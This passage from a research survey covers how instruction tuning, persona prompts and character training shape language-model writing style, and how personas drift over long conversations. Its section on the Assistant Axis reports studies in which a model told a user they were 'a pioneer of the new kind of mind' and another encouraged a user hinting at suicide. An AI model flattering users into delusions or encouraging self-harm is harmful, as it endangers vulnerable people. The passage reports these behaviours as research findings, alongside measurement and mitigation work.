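The design of both studies favors base models, because continuing a text is exactly what they were trained to do, while a tuned model needs an added instruction to continue the text rather than comment on it. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) object in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* that such tests mainly measure what a model learned in pretraining, because the sample already contains the style. The results are good evidence that tuned models are worse at imitating a sample. They are weaker evidence about what happens when a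 user only describes the text they want, and base models can hardly be tested that way. The results also don't separate the effects of supervised tuning and preference training, since the tuned Llama models had been through both.

### Base models have some of the same habits

Two studies from 2026 complicate the view that tuning creates the style. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, counted 24 features, including headings, lists, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into", in 1,000 texts from each model. Mahapatra then divided each feature's frequency in the model's output by its frequency in a large sample of web text and other documents, so a ratio of 1 means the two are equal. The table gives the average ratio over all features for four pairs of models.

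| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that instruction tuning and preference training do not cause the distortions. The data does not support so strong a claim. The average rose in three of the four pairs, and a few extreme features make the averages so unstable that even a large real change might not be statistically significant.

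Headings account for more than 80% of the tuned OLMo model's average. The model used headings about 2,100 times as often as they appeared in the comparison sample, where the software had found almost none. The same output would have a ratio of about 2.6 against the sample used for most of the other models, which contained far more headings.

Mahapatra's own explanation of the results reveals another problem with the comparison. All 15 prompts in the study asked for explanatory essays, on subjects such as remote work and climate change. If headings appeared in 2% of all documents but in 40% of explanatory articles, a model that reproduced human habits perfectly would use them 20 times as often in these essays as people do across all documents. High ratios in base models may therefore reflect the kind of text requested more than any distortion. Reinhart's results avoid this problem because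 each model text was compared with a human continuation of the same document.

The other study, *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026), found less formatting after tuning. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced 28 headings, list items and similar features in 8,186 words, and the tuned version produced 5 in 9,241 words. Each figure comes from ten essays, so one or two essays with long lists could account for much of the difference. In the paper's main experiment, the tuned model produced 1.9 such features per 1,000 words on everyday essay topics, more than three times its rate in the base-model comparison. That comparison used compressed copies of both models, which may have affected the result.

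Without any instructions about style, GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, GPT-5.4 used 1.4, and two tuned Llama models used none. Eight human essays averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. So tuning does not push em dash use in a single direction, and developers can change it from one model to the next. Freeburg attributes most of the variation to reinforcement learning from human feedback. That is plausible but untested, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the base versions of their models.

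These findings are compatible with Reinhart's. The average for Llama 3.1 8B fell slightly in Mahapatra's study too. Both 2026 studies mostly counted formatting, punctuation and stock phrases, while the clearest differences in Reinhart's study were grammatical. A tuned model can use fewer headings than its base version and still write more participial clauses.

Base models may also have picked up some of the style from chatbot output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation* points out that recent base models could have been pretrained on other models' output, whereas davinci-002's training data is relatively free of it. This might help explain why the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the comparison sample, though prompts that all ask for formal essays would also raise the figure.

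Following a model through its training gives better evidence of what each stage adds. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, write short stories as base models, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and after direct preference optimization (DPO). For all ten prompts, the stories became more predictable at each stage, as measured by the fully trained model in each family. Supervised tuning therefore narrows the writing, and preference training narrows it further. The trained models' stories were also more predictable when measured by a model from the other family, with surprisal per token falling by 7% to 9% for OLMo 2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr.

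Another approach is to alter a finished model. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) estimates how post-training has shifted a model's internal activity and removes that shift while the model writes. This weakens the typical AI style, which is evidence that post-training contributes to it.

Some habits, however, do not come from ordinary SFT or DPO. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a Mandarin construction of the "not X, but Y" kind in answers to 1,061 prompts. Commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 for people. Ten of the 12 open base, SFT and DPO models used it less than 0.5 times. Something in the commercial models' data or later training probably produced the habit, but the comparison does not show what.

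### A uniform style can still be incoherent

A linguist writing in Scientific American in 2025 describes each chatbot's habits as an idiolect, a person's individual way of using language. An idiolect makes a writer recognisable, but a competent writer also adapts to the occasion. A model's style can be uniform and still incoherent if it ignores register. A model can also switch between voices for no apparent reason.

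In Reinhart's study, GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as the human authors, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts. Reinhart and colleagues point out that such words are unremarkable in fiction but stand out in a newspaper article or an academic paper. Repeating them in every genre makes the writing worse and its author easy to identify.

Nieth's group tested register by describing a situation to the models instead of giving them a text to continue. For example, they told a model that it was taking part in an online writing forum and gave it a story idea. Seven tuned models with downloadable weights wrote texts in five registers: conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news. None of them matched the human texts as closely as two random samples of human texts matched each other. Conversation was especially difficult, and all the models made it too informational.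 Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little.

Versions of Qwen 3 came closest to people in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus 70B came closest in academic and how-to writing. An average over all registers would hide this difference.

Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, examined how much replies in a conversation reuse the grammar of the previous speaker, as people's replies often do. The study compared eight pairs of base and tuned models at 1,901 points in human dialogues. The tuned models' replies shared more grammatical structures with the preceding turn than the base models' did, but they also shared more with turns from unrelated conversations, and the gap between the two was smaller for the tuned models. Once the analysis accounted for how many structures each reply contained, the tuned models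 had about 40% lower odds of reusing one from the preceding turn. Much of their apparent adaptation may therefore come from writing fuller sentences, which share structures with almost any turn.

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared *New York Times* opening paragraphs with text from six base models from 2023 and six newer tuned models. About a third of the newspaper's sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with 35% to 39% for the base models and only 1% to 4% for the tuned ones. The tuned models' grammar and vocabulary were also less varied. However, the two groups differed in more than tuning. They were different models with different prompts, and only the tuned ones were told to write as a professional journalist. Low variety is also not always a fault, since a newspaper has many writers and one writer would naturally vary less than all of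 them together.

The same objection applies to Nieth and colleagues' finding that the models varied less than people in four of the five registers. A model meant to write as one author should vary less than hundreds of people writing in the same register. A fairer comparison would use one person's writing in several registers, but large collections of such writing are hard to find.

### Measuring register and mixed voices

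A hypothetical example shows why a test of style must examine each register separately. Three assistants write equal numbers of legal letters and birthday messages, and someone measures the average sentence length of each text. The first assistant adapts to the register, the second writes everything in one style, and the third picks one of two styles at random. Individual texts vary around each average with a standard deviation of 2 words.

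| Assistant | Legal letters | Birthday messages | Variance between registers | Variance within registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts to the register | 26 words | 10 words | 64 | 4 |
| One flat style | 18 words | 18 words | 0 | 4 |
| Two voices at random | 26 or 10 words | 26 or 10 words | 0 | 68 |

The total variance is the sum of the last two columns. It is 68 for both the first and the third assistant, so it does not distinguish good adaptation from a random mixture. It does distinguish the flat style, whose total is only 4. High variance within a register points to mixed voices, and low variance between registers means the model hardly adapts.

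Variance between registers can still be of the wrong kind, for instance if the birthday messages have the long sentences. A test of register therefore also needs human texts for comparison. Nieth's group used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of texts by how similar their features are:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k}_{\text{model, model}}+\overline{k}_{\text{human, human}}-2\,\overline{k}_{\text{model, human}}.$$

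Each $\overline{k}$ is the average similarity between pairs of texts from the sets named. The result is close to zero if the model's texts resemble the human texts as much as the texts within each set resemble each other. The group calculated this result separately for each register, using 67 of Biber's features and 600 texts per set.

Mixed voices are easier to detect with repeated answers to one request, because the register then stays the same. A tester can sort the answers by some feature, such as the type of opening, and calculate the Simpson index, which Gude's group used for grammar and vocabulary:

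$$D=1-\sum_i p_i^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers of type $i$. $D$ is the chance that two randomly chosen answers are of different types. For the model with 70% friendly openings it is 0.42. The tester has to use the same sampling settings as the product, since always taking the likeliest token would give zero and hide the mixture.

Measures of style should depend on the topic as little as possible, because varied content can look like varied style. *Creative Priming* (2026) compares how often texts use function words, which researchers have long used to identify authors, and separately counts headings, bold text and lists. It applies these measures to methods that train models to give more varied answers. One of them, DARLING, doubled the use of lists and changed function-word frequencies more than any other method, so much of the variety it added was in style rather than ideas.

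Another option is a style embedding, a list of numbers that a trained program assigns to a text so that texts by the same author get similar lists. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, tested one on texts from Reinhart's collection. Given a passage, the program had to tell the human continuation from GPT-4o's by choosing the one closer in style to the passage. It was right for all 100 podcast transcripts but only 55% of academic articles, where guessing would give 50%. A tester who relied on it could conclude that a model's academic writing had a consistent style when the tool could not detect the differences.

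All of these tests can be run on single answers, and a model that passes them may still change its tone halfway through a long conversation.

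## How tone and persona shift during a conversation

A chatbot's tone can change during a conversation without anyone asking it to. Researchers call this persona drift. A persona is the character a model presents, including its voice, its attitudes and the way it describes itself. Persona drift is a loss of stylistic coherence between the turns of one conversation rather than between separate requests.

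### What short training examples leave open

Instruction tuning lowers the loss only on the conversations in the training data. If most of these have one or two turns, as they do for Apertus, two models can fit the data equally well and still behave differently at the twentieth turn.

The model's behavior at the twentieth turn then depends heavily on pretraining, which taught it to continue a text in keeping with what came before. That text now includes nineteen user messages and nineteen of the model's own replies. Suppose, as a toy example, that the model's predictions depend on which of two characters is replying, a reserved assistant or a confiding friend, and that training has set the odds at 99 to 1 for the assistant. If each intimate exchange is 1.5 times as likely with the friend as with the assistant, the odds are still about 4 to 1 for the assistant after 8 exchanges, but after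 12 they favor the friend. Real models do not contain two distinct characters, but the example shows how small pieces of evidence, including the model's own replies, can add up.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a related argument that post-training never defines the assistant coherently, so the model has to fill in the character from pretraining text and from training examples of assistants behaving in different ways.

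### Two chatbots and eight rounds

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early measurement in which two copies of the same chatbot talked to each other for eight rounds. One copy played the user and the other was tested, each with its own system prompt. For example, the tested copy might be told to reply in French and the simulated user to be joyful.

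To check each round, the researchers replaced the simulated user's message with a fixed probe question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had the tested copy answer it. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, in this case by its confidence that the text was French. The probe was the same in every round, so harder questions could not explain a falling score.

In 200 conversations between two copies of Llama-2 70B Chat, the tested copy's average score for following its system prompt fell steadily over eight rounds. It also began to follow the other copy's instruction. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its instructions. The 100 system prompts covered characters, languages, answer formats and facts to remember, so the results concern instructions in general more than tone.

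Li and colleagues suspected that the cause lay in attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. The model gives every earlier token $i$ a score $s_i$ for its relevance to the current position, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Each layer of a language model has many attention heads working in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and combines information from them in proportion to those weights. The system prompt's share of a head's attention is the total weight on the prompt's tokens. Because all the weights add up to one, any weight on the rest of the conversation leaves less for the prompt. If every token had the same weight, a 100-token system prompt would get half the attention in a text of 200 tokens and 2.5% in a text of 4,000.

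In the Llama-2 7B attention head that the researchers plotted, the share of attention going to the system prompt stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. They explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which the chatbot's own tokens stay close to the system prompt in the internal representation, while the user's messages bring in unrelated material.

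The evidence so far shows only that attention to the system prompt and obedience to it fall together. The group therefore raised the prompt's share of attention directly, replacing a share $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and shrinking the other weights to match. With $k=0.5$, a share of 10% becomes 32%. The model then followed its system prompt better, which supports the explanation, although extra attention might strengthen an instruction regardless of what had weakened it. The change also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, as did repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. When the two methods lowered the score by similar amounts, the attention method worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better later.

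*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measures how a prompt's influence fades inside small open models. Xiang gave each model two different prompts followed by the same human-written text and compared the model's internal states. After $t$ tokens of shared text, the difference was roughly proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers. At $\alpha=0.6$, making the text ten times as long reduces the difference to about a quarter. Raising the attention scores of the prompt's tokens could stop the fading, which is good evidence that competition for attention causes it in these models. But Xiang warns that attention weights alone are misleading, because some tokens attract a lot of attention and pass on little information.

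The experiment uses the same text after both prompts, which removes one way a persona can persist. In a real conversation, a chatbot told to be sarcastic can continue in the style of its own earlier sarcastic replies, even after the instruction has lost most of its influence.

### The Assistant Axis

Attention decay cannot explain why a chatbot without a system prompt drifts, because there is no instruction whose influence could fade. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studies this case in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. It looks for a direction in the models' activations (the lists of numbers that the inner layers compute for each token) that separates the default assistant from other characters.

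They had each model play 275 roles, including a consultant, a pirate and a ghost. Every role had five system prompts and the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. A judge model identified the responses that really played the role, and the group averaged the activations over them to get one list of numbers, $\bar h_r$, for each role $r$. They did the same for responses in which the model answered as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between that default average and the mean of the $R$ role averages:

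$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r.$$

With $v$ scaled to length one, the projection $\langle h,v\rangle$ shows how far an activation $h$ lies towards the assistant end.

Such a difference exists between any two sets of responses, so the group needed other evidence that it was meaningful. They compared the roles with one another and found that these varied most along a similar direction in all three models, with characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. Moving the activations along the axis also changed the models' behavior. When told that it was a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen. When the researchers pushed it away from the assistant end, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than a decade of experience.

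The axis seems to come partly from pretraining. When the group pushed base models towards the assistant end, the models described themselves more often as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants, and less often in spiritual terms. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis but uses it only as a measuring scale, because other directions may also represent the assistant.

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had three stronger models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three tested models stayed in the assistant's normal range when they helped with coding and writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

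A statistical model given only the user's latest message could explain 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. A reply's position therefore depended mostly on what the user had just written, so "drift" may be a slightly misleading word. Still, each message builds on the conversation before it, so gradual escalation can shift the model's replies. Requests for checklists, explanations and edits kept the models near the assistant end of the axis. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests for a particular literary voice moved them away from it.

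Movement along the axis can have serious consequences. In one conversation, a simulated user came to believe they were uncovering a new kind of AI consciousness, and Qwen told them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama encouraged a user who hinted at suicide. But distance from the assistant does not by itself make a reply harmful, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from it and the demon role led to more harmful answers.

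The group's remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum value $\tau$ for the projection:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0).$$

If $\tau$ is 5, the formula adds $2v$ to raise a projection of 3 to 5, and leaves a projection of 7 unchanged. The researchers applied this at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a model a persona to make it misbehave. The models' overall scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with capping, the models still offered support but suggested talking to other people.

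There is limited evidence that capping does not harm performance. Lu's group chose the settings based on results from those same tests, which did not include fiction or role-play. Users who want a ghost story in a particular voice want the model to leave its usual persona, and a cap may well make such writing blander. The 60% figure also comes from deliberate attacks, whereas the evidence on gradual drift consists of a few replayed conversations. A developer needs access to a model's internals to use the method, and the group did not test it on any frontier model.

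### Long coding sessions

Coding conversations hardly shifted Lu's models, but they lasted at most 15 turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used real coding sessions. The main one had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps by a Claude coding agent. They gave text from 12 points in this session to 23 models from ten organisations. At each point they copied the context, asked an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded it, so that no question could affect a later answer.

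The 25 questions concern the model's identity, experiences, preferences, relationship with the user, and feelings about coding. One asks for its favorite programming language. After the real session, a model might choose Python, while after meaningless filler text of the same length it might say it has no preferences. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), and the drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

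On the five coding questions, 17 of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 2.23 to 1.40, while Llama 3.3 70B did not drift. Claude Opus 4.1 also had a gap near zero, but it scored only 0.88 after filler, so it had little room to fall. Arithmetic and general-knowledge questions had essentially no gap, and questions such as "Who are you?" had very little.

The probes therefore mainly measure whether the model talks about itself as if it had tastes and experiences. Developers decide through character training whether an assistant should do that, and they could reasonably choose either way. The practical effects are easier to judge. When Ding and colleagues asked for a single command with no introduction, the four Claude models in the main comparison broke the format more often after the real session than after filler. At one late point, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers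 were 13.8 times as long as after filler. When the prompt specified the exact output, such as one word, the session made no difference.

All 23 models read a transcript that Claude had written, so some may have been imitating Claude's manner instead of losing their own. The group later tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 57 sessions from 29 donors, including 25 from OpenAI's Codex. The average gap was 0.165 with the main judge and −0.116 with a GPT judge, so the evidence that this model drifts at all is weak. The judges did agree that Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Among models added in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

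The drift appeared early in a session rather than building up over hours. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step, and Sonnet 4.6 reached the same figure by step 25. In the 57 sessions, the gap was present at the earliest checkpoint and then declined slightly. Shuffled text from the same session and text from unrelated sessions had about the same effect, which suggests that the models were responding to the general manner of a working session.

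When a session grows too long, the software replaces older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. This does not reset the persona. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, too little to distinguish from zero. This may be because the summary still describes a working session, and if a few steps are enough to cause drift, the messages that follow can quickly cause it again.

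Reminders worked much better. The group inserted different texts into ten of the sessions and tested Sonnet 5 on the coding questions.

| Inserted text | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Instruction, stated before the session text and again before the question | 2.99 |
| Instruction stated once, with an example exchange | 2.91 |
| Unrelated exchange about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Unrelated exchange about unit conversions | 2.00 |
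| Unrelated exchange about note headings | 1.90 |
| Nothing | 1.54 |

Even an unrelated exchange raised the score, so part of the effect comes from any short, orderly interruption. The highest scores are also less impressive than they look, because the instruction includes the sentence "You don't have aesthetic preferences", which practically supplies the answer when the next question asks for a favorite language. They show that a model can still follow a recent instruction after a long session, but not that its whole manner has returned to what it was.

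*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) tested reminders on a persona with a broader set of traits. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, and judge models rated 18 symptoms every four turns. No method eliminated drift, but repeating the full persona description reduced it by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. Reminding the model only when its ratings had changed worked no better than reminding it on a fixed schedule. Specific corrections written by a separate model reduced drift by 87%, but that model could see which symptom ratings had changed, so it was correcting exactly what the judges measured.

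Ding's group also tried pushing Qwen 3 32B's activations back towards the assistant end of the Assistant Axis. The activations shifted back, but the model's scores on the probes did not recover. The axis may not capture what these probes measure. But the group changed only one layer, and Lu and colleagues had found that capping had a useful effect only when applied to several layers at once.

### Sarcastic and cold personas over 100 turns

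Lu's group studied how models move away from the default assistant persona. A model that starts with a different persona can also move towards it. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) tested this in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* with 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, on entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered every script once with no persona, once with a system prompt to be sarcastic, and once with a system prompt to be cold and machine-like. A judge model scored the resulting 90,000 replies from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

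Models prompted to be sarcastic or cold drifted away from those personas over 100 turns. Under the sarcastic prompt, the estimated score for inappropriate communication fell by about 3 points for DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, but by only 0.15 for Gemini. Under the cold prompt, the score for empathic language rose by 0.48 to 0.82 points in all three models.

To find the direction of the shift, Reani and colleagues compared each reply with the same model's default reply to the same message. The table gives the average distance between the two replies' scores early and late in the conversations. It covers harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness for the sarcastic persona, and empathy and human-likeness for the cold one.

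| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

All the distances shrank, so the researchers describe the change as a return to the default. For whoever wrote the system prompt, it is still drift, because the persona they asked for weakened. But the two personas changed in opposite ways, each towards the model's usual manner, so the word "drift" is misleading if it suggests aimless change. This pattern fits the idea that training has made one character much more likely than the others, and that the model reverts to it as the system prompt loses influence.

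The distances are weaker evidence for that idea than they seem. A sarcastic persona starts out scoring far more inappropriate than the default, so almost any softening brings it closer, even if the replies end up sounding nothing like the default. A stronger test would also compare the wording and grammar of the replies.

A simpler possible cause is that the system prompt may have dropped out of the models' context. The software kept only a sliding window of each conversation, and the paper does not say whether the prompt always stayed inside it. Without the prompt, the models had no instruction to be sarcastic or cold. Gemini's steady sarcasm does not rule this out, since it could have been imitating its own recent replies.

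### Telling drift from adaptation

A good conversationalist would make some of the same changes of tone. In Reani's study, the sarcastic personas moved further towards the default in finance, medicine and mental health than in entertainment. A person told to be sarcastic might also stop when someone describes a panic attack. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, points out that speakers naturally adapt to each other, and accepts a change of tone if the context or the user calls for it and the speaker signals it openly.

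The requirement to signal seems too strict for tone. A model that reverses its position on a medical question should say so, but few people announce that they are about to speak more gently. A better criterion is whether something in the conversation called for the change, though researchers disagree on how to apply it. In *ConvoDrift*, Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of conversations in which the tone changes gradually while the meaning stays the same, and they treat the change as following the user's preferences. A model that never changed its tone would do badly by that standard and well on Li's test. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) even uses "persona drift" to mean a failure to keep to what the user wants. It requires the model to decide whether each new piece of evidence should revise its picture of the user, leave it unchanged or be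 kept separate from it.

A test can separate the two by controlling when the user gives a reason to change. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses simulated users whose preferences change at planned points, along with a control group of about 10% whose preferences never change. The same design would work for tone. In both groups, the tester measures the change in tone, $\Delta$, between an early and a late answer to the same probe question. Any change in the control group is drift, and the adaptation is what the signal adds:

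$$\text{adaptation}=\Delta_{\text{signal}}-\Delta_{\text{control}}.$$

Suppose judges rate formality from 1 to 7, and both groups start at 5. In the control group, formality falls to 4.2 by turn 30, so the drift is −0.8. In the other group, the user starts writing casually at turn 15, and formality falls to 2.5. The total change is −2.5, of which −1.7 is adaptation. A model that did not adapt would score the same in both groups, however much it drifted. The tester can also have the user return to the original style at turn 30. A model that adapts should then become more formal again, but there is no reason to expect this from one that has only drifted.

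Following the user is not always right, however. When Qwen told a user that they were a pioneer, it was responding to what that user seemed to want, so the change would count as adaptation under this test. Testers therefore also need to decide beforehand what should stay fixed whatever the user does. For example, a shop's assistant might need to stay polite and describe the returns policy accurately, even when a customer has been swearing at it for twenty turns.

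## Training tone and character as a separate step

Instruction data teach a model what a good answer contains, and only incidentally who is giving it. Suppose a tiramisu recipe in the training data is 400 tokens long, and only ten of those tokens, perhaps a greeting and a joke about the coffee, reflect the writer's voice. Every token counts equally in the loss, so those ten make up 2.5% of what the model learns to predict from that example. The next example may come from a writer with a different voice.

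A developer who wants a particular voice can describe it in a system prompt or make it the model's default through further training. A prompt is cheaper, and the developer can rewrite it in a minute. But personas set this way tend to weaken over long conversations and can affect how well the model does its task.

### What a persona in the prompt costs

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, measured this drawback with requests from real users who had told a chatbot to answer in a role, such as a cardiologist or a data scientist. They wrote each request with and without the role, and added the same checkable constraints to both versions, such as a word limit or a fixed closing phrase. Each of eight models had about 2,680 conversations of up to five turns with a simulated user. A program checked the constraints as in IFEval, and a judge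 model scored most other qualities from 1 to 5.

The task score in the table is the average of four of the judge's scores: accuracy, expert depth, completeness of the result, and consistency with earlier turns. The last two columns give the percentage of prompts for which the model met every constraint under strict scoring.

| Model | Change in task score with a role | Constraints met, no role | Constraints met, with a role |
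|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | +0.58 | 76.9 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +0.55 | 80.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | +0.58 | 80.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +0.65 | 84.5 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.34 | 78.4 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.23 | 89.4 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.01 | 89.0 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.12 | 74.9 | 58.0 |

One request was for a way to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. When the prompt gave no role, the answer described a generic prediction pipeline. When the words "as a data scientist" were added, the answer addressed the shortage of septic patients in the data and included a warning that the large amounts of fluid usually given can be dangerous after a brain injury. It scored 4.2 for expert depth, compared with 1.0 for the generic answer.

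The loss in instruction following is better established than the gain in task scores, because it doesn't depend on a judge. When Ji and colleagues had Gemini, GPT and Claude models rescore 200 of the pairs, the gains in depth and completeness remained. The changes in accuracy and in consistency across turns, which make up the other half of the task score, are doubtful because they were positive with some judges and negative with others.

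Answers with a role also contained more unsupported details, such as statistics and names of institutions. Controlling for answer length eliminated this difference but not the loss in instruction following.

Rewording alone probably can't explain a loss this large. In Dong's tests, three rewordings lowered GPT-5's score by only 5.5 points, while GPT-5.4 lost 20 points here. The models mostly broke constraints on the body of the text and kept those on its outer structure, possibly because each role has its own writing conventions. A cardiologist's guideline normally contains doses, abbreviations and lists, which are hard to fit into exactly eight sentences.

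These personas were professional roles in the user's message, so the results may not apply to a system prompt that only sets a tone. A request for a dry or friendly manner does not imply a profession's habits and might do less harm.

### Open Character Training

*Character training* is further training that gives the assistant a particular persona by default. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version in *Open Character Training*. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on 11 personas each, including a humorous, a poetic and a deliberately malicious one.

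The training was meant to change the style of answers more than their content. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama replied only that it couldn't help. The sarcastic and poetic versions didn't say where to buy them either, but the sarcastic one suggested that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic one used the image of rivers carving stone.

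For each persona, the group first wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. One statement for the humorous assistant begins, "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". The idea comes from Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model critiques its own answers according to written principles. Anthropic's 2023 principles were instructions for choosing the better of two responses, and they dealt more with content than the persona statements do.

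The group then used DPO, a form of preference training. For each request, the chosen answer came from a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, with the constitution in its system prompt, and the rejected answer came from the model in training, without the constitution. Some requests came from LIMA's dataset, and the group wrote or generated others to bring out each statement in the constitution.

DPO suits this purpose because its loss depends only on how the two answers differ. If both contain the same recipe, the recipe largely cancels out and the model learns mainly from how each answer presents it. But the answers also differ in quality and in the general style of the models that wrote them, so the trained model probably picks up some of GLM's style along with the persona. The group also added a small amount of the ordinary loss on the chosen answers to help the model generalise.

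In the last stage, the group trained the model with SFT on 12,000 transcripts it had written after DPO. Of these, 10,000 were responses to ten prompts about its own character, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography. The nonchalant version of Llama said its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The other 2,000 were ten-turn conversations in which the model played both speakers with the same persona. In one, two sarcastic speakers discussed at length how to watch paint dry.

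Maiya and colleagues suspect that these transcripts teach details of the character that the constitution leaves out, but they did not vary the transcripts to test this. The transcripts also keep a single voice over many turns, which ordinary instruction data mostly do not. However, they don't represent real use well, since few users talk exactly like their assistant.

The group left the original weights unchanged and trained small additions to them, a method called LoRA. For a weight matrix $W$, the model uses

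$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and training changes only these two. The group set $r=64$ and $\alpha=128$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together contain about 0.5 million, or 3% as many. This may have limited the damage to the models' other abilities.

### Which traits the models adopt

A model's description of its own personality is a poor guide to how it behaves, so Maiya's group tested the models indirectly. In a system prompt, they named two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered a real user's request, and a judge decided which trait the answer showed.

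From 25,000 such judgements, the group calculated an Elo score for each trait, as in chess rankings. In the standard form of the system, a trait with score $R_A$ should be chosen over one with score $R_B$ with probability

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A lead of 200 points, for example, means that the model should pick the higher-scoring trait about 76% of the time.

Before character training, the three models ranked the traits differently. Qwen tended to be methodical and formal, Llama colloquial, and Gemma excitable or even anxious. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.44, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. After training on the "loving" persona, a gentle and supportive assistant, the correlation rose to 0.87. The scores also spread further apart, so the models chose some traits much more consistently than before.

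The method could also distinguish similar personas. Llama trained on the "flourishing" persona, which tells hard truths for the good of humanity, moved further towards ethics and away from sycophancy than the loving version did. In both versions, traits such as arrogance lost points, although the constitutions describe only desired behavior. Some traits had to lose points because Elo scores are relative, but those that did were generally the opposites of the desired ones.

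The rise to 0.87 does not show that a constitution alone makes different models converge. All three models learned from the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, and GLM also judged which trait each answer showed. If GLM has its own way of being gentle, the three models could have learned it and the judge could have recognised it. A better test would use a different teacher for each model and a judge from another model family.

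### How firmly the character holds

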